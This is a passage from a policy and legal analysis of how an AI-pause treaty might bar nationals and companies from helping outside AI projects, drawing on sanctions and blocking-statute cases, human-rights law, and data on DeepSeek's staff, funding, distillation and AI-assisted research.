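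Bribery remained illegal during the pause, and a later administration could still prosecute it. As Proskauer pointed out, the time limit for charges is five years, and prosecutors can have it suspended for up to three more while they seek evidence abroad. Britain, France and Switzerland also announced a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025. Delay would do more damage under an AI agreement, because a training run can finish long before a new president takes office. Members could reduce this risk by letting any member prosecute a company that does business on its territory, even if the company's home government has decided not to. After Britain dropped its investigation of BAE, the United States prosecuted the company, which pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid $400 million.

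### Why companies are easier to reach

The engineer can avoid arrest by flying to another country, but her contractor can't move its office lease, customers, business licence and bank accounts so easily. If the chances of detection and proof stay at 50% each and the contractor has enough assets in member states, it can be punished without anyone being taken into custody. Its overall chance of punishment is then 25%, five times hers. A $50 million fine would have an expected cost of $12.5 million, far more than a staffing firm could earn from one engineer. Fines need to be on that scale, unlike the one the French court imposed on Lafarge.

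Companies also report themselves, which individuals rarely do. In a 2014 study of 427 concluded foreign bribery cases, the OECD found that about a third had come to light this way. American prosecutors may drop charges against a company that reports promptly, cooperates and gives up the profits from the bribery. Companies accept such deals because they fear someone else will report them first, so disclosures are likely to fall when enforcement weakens.

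A member can strengthen that fear by making companies responsible for people who work for them. Britain's 2010 act makes a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The rule also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain. An AI version would apply to a contractor that supplied staff to a barred laboratory without checking the client. It would not reach the laboratory if all the laboratory's assets were in the host state.

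The engineer's prosecutors could also get the missing evidence from the contractor. If it faced a large fine, it would probably hand over its invoices, its messages with her and the client's name in return for a smaller one. With that evidence, a court that allows trial in absence could convict her and seize any property she had left in her home country, even if she never left the host country.

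## Conflicts with other states' laws and with individual rights

Companies are easier to punish than people, but a laboratory's foreign subsidiary must also obey the courts of the state where it is incorporated (the host state). If a treaty member orders the parent company to stop the subsidiary's work, the host state can order the subsidiary to continue. Governments have disputed such orders since the 1960s. A ban that applies to a member's own citizens gives the host state less reason to object, but it restricts those citizens' freedom to leave the country, do research and publish their findings.

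### Fruehauf and Sensor

In the mid-1960s the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France, a French company mostly owned by Americans, and planned to export them to China. The United States had an embargo on China, and when American authorities began investigating, the parent group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Cancelling would have exposed the company to damages of more than five million francs, and over 600 employees would have lost their jobs if it collapsed.

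The minority French directors went to a commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months so that it could perform the contract. The American directors argued that the court had no jurisdiction to interfere in the company's management. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, reasoning that judges should put a company's interests above those of particular shareholders, even the majority. The court relied on French company law and did not decide how far American law could reach. The US Treasury took no further action because Americans no longer controlled the company.

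A non-member's court could likewise put a laboratory's subsidiary under an administrator and let the administrator finish the training run. A Dutch court used this method as recently as October 2025, when it put nearly all of the Chinese company Wingtech's voting rights in the chipmaker Nexperia under an independent administrator. Wingtech sued in China in May 2026, seeking control of Nexperia and about $1.2 billion, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

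The second clash began in June 1982, when President Reagan extended an embargo on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The embargo also covered foreign firms that made equipment under American licences, even if they had already signed their contracts. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for use in the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver them because of the embargo, and the buyer sued.

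On 17 September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, rejecting each possible legal ground for applying American law to a Dutch company. Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands, so the nationality principle did not cover it. The protective principle did not apply because the embargo served foreign policy, not American security. The court also found that the sale had no direct, unlawful effect inside the United States. The European Community had made similar objections that August, citing the *Barcelona Traction* judgment (Voetelink 2022, *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*).

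These arguments would protect a laboratory's foreign subsidiary from a member's ban, but not the member's citizens who work there. An AI agreement would therefore be much easier to defend if it bound citizens and parent companies and left the subsidiary itself to the host's law.

### Ordered to stop and to continue

Dresser-France, another American-owned company, had the earliest delivery date for the Soviet pipeline. The French government formally ordered it to complete and deliver its compressors. On 26 August 1982, while French police supervised the loading, the US Commerce Department cut the company off from all American exports and technology, according to Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*. The commerce secretary estimated that such orders would cost Dresser-France and three other European companies between $75 million and $600 million each over three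 years. American companies stood to lose about $600 million in sales.

Neither government gave way in court. Reagan lifted the embargo on 13 November and announced an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but within hours France denied being a party to it. If a member and a host also took five months to settle such a conflict, the host would probably have the trained model by then.

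### The European blocking statute

Many governments have blocking statutes, which forbid people or firms to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96 in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. EU companies may not comply with those laws, EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them, and companies can sue for losses they cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests.

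The leading case, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), arose after the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, although the bank had always paid on time. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. A German court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the cancellation was legal.

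The judges held that the prohibition applies even if no American official has ordered the company to act. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it must prove otherwise. If Telekom could not, the German court could declare the cancellation void, unless the effect on Telekom would be disproportionate. To decide that, the court had to weigh the statute's aims against Telekom's likely losses, and could take into account that Telekom had never asked the Commission for permission.

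The maximum German fine was €500,000, which was tiny compared with half the group's revenue. Enforcement has also been rare. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG for closing Cuban customers' accounts, but dropped the case when the bank got American permission to restore them. Companies usually obey whichever government can do them more harm. Voetelink notes that the Swiss-Dutch company Allseas stopped laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost immediately when threatened with American sanctions. EU governments disagreed about the pipeline and had not added those sanctions to the annex.

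### China's orders of 2026

China issued blocking rules in January 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when its commerce ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The order covers foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Companies can apply for an exemption if they would suffer exceptional hardship, Fortune (2026) reported.

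China issued a second, broader set of rules in April 2026. Within about a month, officials used them to forbid cooperation with an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The case involved no sanctions, and the EU had not announced any penalty. Debevoise thinks the new rules arguably also apply to people outside China. If China stayed out of an AI agreement, it could use the rules to stop banks and cloud providers in China from giving evidence to members' investigators.

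Private lawsuits may worry companies more than fines. Early in 2026 the Chinese energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million after the banks failed to complete a transfer, citing American sanctions. Morrison Foerster reports that courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when it wrote. A barred Chinese laboratory might similarly sue an American cloud provider's subsidiary for closing the laboratory's account.

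### What a treaty would change

A state may regulate conduct in another state if that state consents. Members of an AI agreement could therefore accept one another's bans in advance and promise not to block them. The European Union would only have to keep those bans off the list of foreign laws annexed to its blocking statute. China would need a specific exemption, because its rules let officials act against almost any foreign measure they consider improper. Members should also agree whose order prevails if two of them claim jurisdiction over the same subsidiary.

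A non-member host has made no such promise, and members cannot waive its objections. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry restated its opposition to unilateral sanctions that lack UN authorisation (Global Times, *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law*, 2026). A treaty between a dozen states would not provide that authorisation. The ministry also objected when the United States took the milder step of telling its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, calling American policy "discriminatory restrictive measures" (闫, *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). China's law against foreign sanctions allows officials to counter measures it describes with the same phrase.

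If a host state refuses its consent, private contracts can partly substitute for it. Voetelink argues that foreign buyers accept American export rules when they sign contracts containing them, though the European Community called this a misuse of contracts in 1982. Chip and cloud suppliers in member states could require customers to accept the agreement's computing limits. A host state's court might refuse to enforce that term, but the supplier could still stop providing updates and repairs.

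A host state can also use a blocking order against an individual. American law might require an American engineer in Shanghai to leave a project while Chinese law forbade her to comply. She could resign, and the international ban on forced labour should protect her if she did. Her position would be harder if she managed the project and had to dismiss staff or cut off a customer.

### The right to leave

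Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The United States is a party to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

In 1999 the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the covenant, explained that these limits require a restriction to be suited to its aim, proportionate, and the least intrusive one that would work. As an example of an unacceptable restriction, the committee cited stopping someone from leaving a country merely because they know state secrets. A rule that barred every frontier AI researcher from leaving because of what they know would be hard to distinguish from that example.

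The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a former rocket engineer a passport for years because of his past access to secrets, so he could not visit his sick father in Germany. The court found that this violated his rights, pointing out that he could have passed on secrets without travelling. AI researchers can likewise help a foreign laboratory remotely.

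A ban on particular work abroad interferes less with the right to leave a country than an exit ban does, because the researcher can still go. An offence of leaving to join a listed project is closer to an exit ban, and requires strong evidence of what the traveller intends to do. American law also lets the government revoke a passport over conduct abroad. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff. He had announced his campaign publicly, so the government already had evidence of his intentions.

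### Research, publication and teaching

Article 19 of the same covenant protects the right to share information "regardless of frontiers", subject to limits necessary for purposes such as national security. A separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which binds China but not the United States, requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. Both freedoms have limits, but a government must justify a ban on an experiment or a lecture separately from a ban on travel.

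In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress could forbid American campaigners to teach listed terrorist groups how to pursue their aims through peaceful legal means, because such training was a service to the groups. People could still speak and write independently in the groups' favour. An AI statute that followed this distinction would forbid an engineer to train a barred laboratory's staff, but would let her publish an article arguing that the laboratory should be legal.

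Publishing a technical method is the hard case because it helps barred laboratories but also informs critics, safety researchers and the public. A paper that halves the cost of a training run helps a barred laboratory as much as a private lesson does, and MIRI's draft treaty lists both publishing and teaching among the forbidden kinds of help. In 1979 an American judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar material. Members should restrict only specific technical details that would clearly advance a prohibited run, and apply the same rule to papers at home and abroad.

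Any criminal ban must also make clear in advance what it forbids. Critics of the foreign fighter offences objected that governments could define terrorism as they liked, and a ban on "dangerous AI research" would have the same fault. Researchers would know much better which jobs to refuse if the ban named the projects and the forbidden tasks.

### People who hold or change nationality

Each state may treat a dual national as its own citizen. If a researcher is a citizen of both a member state and the host state, the member can forbid the work, while the host can protect her from extradition for as long as she stays there. The rule could be harsh on someone who was born a citizen of the member state and left as a baby. The statute could exempt people who have never lived, studied or worked in the member state as adults.

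A state has a weaker legal basis for regulating permanent residents who move abroad than for regulating citizens who do, and permanent residents can usually give up their status more easily than citizens can. A clause could cover permanent residents abroad only while they keep that status.

For people who change nationality, the main question is what they were when they did the work.

| Sequence of events | Can the member punish the work? |
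|---|---|
| She works on the project, then the ban takes effect | Not the earlier work; only what she does afterwards |
| She works on it as a citizen, then renounces citizenship | Yes, for everything up to the renunciation |
| She renounces citizenship, then joins the project | No, unless she helps from the member's territory or the statute has another basis |
| She works on it as a foreigner, then becomes a citizen | Normally only what she does after becoming a citizen |

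The first row follows from Article 15 of the covenant on civil and political rights, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. It also requires that offenders benefit if a later law reduces the penalty. Drafters should therefore specify that removing a project from the list does not excuse work done while it was listed. Otherwise a defendant could argue that the removal ended her liability.

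The last row has exceptions. German criminal law, for example, can apply to people who became German after the act, but generally only if the act was also a crime where they committed it. An AI project that the host state allows would not meet that condition.

The largest gap is that people can renounce their citizenship before joining a listed project, and Gerald Yin's change of nationality suggests that some founders would do so. Member states could not easily refuse to let them, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to change nationality. Employers could instead require anyone given access to the most sensitive research to sign a contract that forbids work for listed projects for two years. If a former citizen broke the contract, a court could award damages and enforce them against her property in the member state.

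### Is the ban proportionate?

Supporters can argue that if a single training run could kill vast numbers of people, preventing it would protect everyone else's most basic right, the right to life. In 2020 the UN committee that oversees the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights endorsed precaution where research could cause unacceptable harm, even before scientists are certain. The ban would also restrict each researcher only slightly. She could still emigrate, criticise the treaty and work on medicine, robotics or AI safety, but could not do abroad what was illegal at home. If the host state refuses every inspection and already has enough chips, treaty members may have few gentler ways to slow the project.

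Opponents can reply that this argument assumes the project is that dangerous and that the ban would slow it, and a court would need proof of both. If other engineers can replace those who leave, the ban would damage careers without preventing the training run. The burden would also fall hardest on immigrants with ties to the host country, as it did under the American chip rule. Governments already misuse security laws against scientists, and they can lower computing limits until they cover ordinary work. Controls on chips, money and companies restrict individuals less, so members should have to show that those controls have failed before imposing a ban.

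Each argument holds under its own assumptions. The first seems stronger when a ban targets a named project whose training run is plausibly catastrophic and covers only people who contribute materially to that run. A ban on every AI job in a non-member state would be disproportionate, because most of those jobs pose no such danger, and it would reduce the risk little more than the narrower ban would.

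### Safeguards that narrow the dispute

The technical body's list of barred projects should include a summary of the evidence for each, and a project should be able to leave the list by accepting inspections. If a listed project changes its name, members should not punish its employees for work they did before they had notice of the change.

Licences would let officials allow harmless jobs at a listed company. The EU's criteria for exemptions from its blocking statute include threats to a company's survival, harm to individual rights, and dangers to human life. An AI regulator could similarly weigh the applicant's family ties and income against how much the job would help the project. It should have to decide within 30 days. The *Bank Melli* judgment suggests that courts would have less sympathy for someone who never applied for a licence, but only if applicants have a real chance of approval.

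Existing staff need personal notice, if the authorities can find them, and perhaps 60 days to leave. During that time, the statute could let them hand over safety duties and collect their belongings, but forbid them to start or improve a prohibited run. These limits would reduce the harm that a general grace period allows.

Appeals have to cover both the listing and the refusal of a licence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled an asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed as a supporter of al-Qaida, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer it. The next year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list. An AI agreement should start with an independent reviewer who can see secret evidence and order a name removed. The ban could stay in force during an appeal,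 since a training run might otherwise finish before the appeal is decided.

Finally, each listing could expire after a year unless the technical body renews it with fresh evidence. Any contractual limit on former employees should be shorter than Bartik's years-long wait for his passport, because knowledge of a particular training method quickly goes out of date. A researcher with old knowledge could still help a foreign project by doing new work there, but that work would remain banned for as long as she was a citizen and the project was listed.

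## How much an outside AI project depends on members' people and money

A ban on working for or funding a foreign AI project slows the project only if it needs the people or money the ban covers. Chinese laboratories provide the best evidence on this, because researchers have traced their staff's careers and some of their investors. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer of the R1 model, seems to have needed few people and little money from abroad. A laboratory in a smaller country might need much more of both.

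### Where DeepSeek's researchers had worked

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of 201 of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five technical papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Forty-nine, or 24%, had held a research post in the United States, according to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of those with American experience had spent only a year there. At the time of the study, 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions and 15 were with American employers.

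A June 2026 Hoover Institution update covers seven papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had worked or studied in the United States. This group was the most cited in the sample, and most of its members were back in China. Of all those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

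These figures record where people worked, not their citizenship. A Chinese citizen with an American doctorate would not break an American nationality rule by joining DeepSeek. A treaty clause would mainly have covered the few authors who were American citizens or still lived in the United States. The 15 with American employers were about 7% of the 2025 sample, and some of them had probably stopped working with DeepSeek.

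The 80 researchers show that DeepSeek benefited from American training, but a treaty clause cannot undo training people have already received. A ban on teaching restricted methods would affect only later students, and DeepSeek's record suggests that Chinese universities could train many of them.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still doing research in the United States in 2025. If China stayed outside an AI agreement and these researchers moved back, they could bring its laboratories more recent know-how than most of DeepSeek's returnees did. A nationality clause would cover only those who had become American citizens.

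### How few people are critical

There is little evidence for the claim that frontier AI depends on a few hundred people. Scher and colleagues added up the published contributor lists of six models, including 470 people for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. For the much smaller critical group, they cite one interview, in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, put the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget at "sub-150".

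Luan was describing the people he would put in charge, and a project might manage with people he would not have chosen. The contributor lists are also hard to compare, since one company may credit everyone who worked on a model and another only its core team. Thirty-one authors appear on all seven of the DeepSeek papers, and ten of them had worked only in China, but appearing on every paper reflects long service as much as importance.

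How long a project is delayed depends on how much worse the replacement researchers are, which nobody has measured. China has a large supply of replacements, but a country with 40 experienced researchers, half of them foreign, may have none.

### Why a smaller country may differ

The United Arab Emirates, where foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, has tried to build advanced models with a small local workforce. When its Technology Innovation Institute developed the Falcon models in 2023, staff of the French company LightOn did much of the work on the training data. If France and a few other countries had forbidden such work, the institute would have lost a much larger share of its expertise than DeepSeek would.

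A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments. If a project loses 80% of its research labour, its progress falls to 0.2^0.55, or about 41%, of the earlier rate, so a year's progress takes about 29 months. The losses in the table are assumptions.

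| What the project loses | Rate of progress | Time needed for one year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of research labour | 97% | 12 months |
| 80% of research labour | 41% | 29 months |
| Half of research compute | 73% | 16 months |
| 80% of labour and half of compute | 30% | 40 months |

DeepSeek is probably closer to the 5% row, and a small state that hires abroad is closer to the 80% rows. The formula gives every researcher equal weight, so it understates the damage if the few who leave are the best.

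How far behind an outside project starts also depends on which countries pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years if China stopped too. By the same formula, if that developer lost 80% of its research labour, the two years would become nearly five.

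### Where the money comes from

American investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all such investments, according to Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money invested in Chinese AI companies in that period. That sum includes what the other investors in each deal paid, so the Americans' own share was smaller. The count also stops before ChatGPT appeared, when a leading model cost far less to train.

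Since then the sums have grown, and Chinese laboratories have relied more on domestic money. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in Chinese AI at $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States. Its figure for China leaves out much of the state's money and what large companies spend from their own profits. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The following month Zhipu, then unlisted, raised at least 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million, from state-linked investors in three Chinese cities.

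DeepSeek needed no outside investors in its early years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that made its money trading Chinese shares, and High-Flyer paid for the laboratory. The fund had spent about a billion yuan on a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia processors before American chip controls began in 2022. The American investment programme would have had no investment to block, although the chip controls might have blocked purchases of processors.

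A rich individual could pay for an outside project's training run of 10²⁶ operations, but experiments, failed runs and salaries cost far more. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, such a run takes about 28 million hours on an H100 processor. At $2.50 an hour that is $70 million, and perhaps two or three times as much if the run is less efficient. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But much of that goes on serving customers, which a project meant only to build a dangerous model would not need to do.

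Countries therefore depend on members in different ways. The Gulf states have money but too few researchers. India has many engineers, but its government's main AI programme has only about $1.25 billion over five years. A funding ban could slow an Indian project considerably, while a staff ban would affect an Emirati project before a funding ban did.

Gulf funds could also replace members' money in other countries' projects, but they have interests in member states to protect. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In early 2024 G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, said it had sold its Chinese holdings after American pressure, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the group that April. A fund with such interests would probably hesitate to back a barred laboratory.

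### Better algorithms cut both ways

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in what AI models can do have come mostly from algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability from the same computing power. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

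If Kaplan is right, a researcher who knows unpublished methods is worth more to an outside project than before. Someone who brings a technique that halves the computation saves the project $35 million on a $70 million run, and saves it money again on every later run. Keeping such people away therefore matters more, but the project also needs less money for a given result, which makes the ban on investment less effective.

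Secret methods do not stay secret for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computation needed to match an existing ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a model now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, a project could match it with 10²⁴ operations after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or little more than one year at the 60-fold rate.

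Those rates come from a period when the leading laboratories were improving their methods as fast as they could, and followers learned from them. If an agreement stopped that research in member states, outsiders would have less to copy and would catch up more slowly.

### AI in place of barred researchers

AI already does some of the research that a treaty would withhold from an outside project by barring members' nationals from working on it. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led a quarter of the work of building its next models. An outside project that could use AI in this way would need fewer people.

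*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, a skill that usually takes researchers years to acquire. It set eight problems, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model, and gave each participant 40 hours of computing on one H100. Participants designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

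The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Anthropic could refuse to serve a barred laboratory, which would then have to use other models. On one test, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 scored 0.59, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 0.45. The leading score had been doubling about every three months, so GLM 5.3 was roughly six months behind Opus 5.5 on this test. However, an Anthropic model wrote the code even when a Chinese model designed the experiments, so a laboratory without American models might do worse than these scores suggest.

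The test also left out some of the hardest parts of research, including choosing which problem to work on. Participants could quickly see how well each attempt had done. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, an earlier Claude model's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, though the drop could be due to chance because there were so few problems. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found nothing new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so this is weak evidence that people are still ahead.

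AI will probably replace the engineers who tune and run experiments before it replaces the few people who set a laboratory's direction. A staff ban would then still hurt a project that lacked people to set its direction, but extending the ban to thousands of other staff would have less effect. If AI tripled the output of the remaining fifth of the staff in the small-state example, a year's progress would take about 16 months instead of 29.

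Those gains also need computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. If he is right, a project with plenty of AI agents but few processors would recover only part of what it lost.

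### What an outside project can get without them

An outside project can get some of the most useful inputs, including published research, without employees or investors from a member state. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is available to everyone, as are DeepSeek's papers. A ban on publishing could not withdraw papers that are already public.

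Open model weights save an outside project more work. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, or trained parameters, can run the model or train it further. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit in their draft. A project that starts from this model gets the result of a training run above that limit without paying for the run.

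A project can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it improved several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from its R1 model. Two of the smaller models were versions of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had released. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Collecting outputs this way requires no researcher to move abroad, and any payment goes from the customer to the American company. Members would have to address it through rules on who may buy AI services and identity checks that are hard to pass with a false name.

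All these inputs lose value if members stop adding to them. A project could rely on old papers, downloaded weights and collected answers for a year or two. After that, it would have to find improvements itself, and it would need skilled researchers and money for experiments more than it did at the start.
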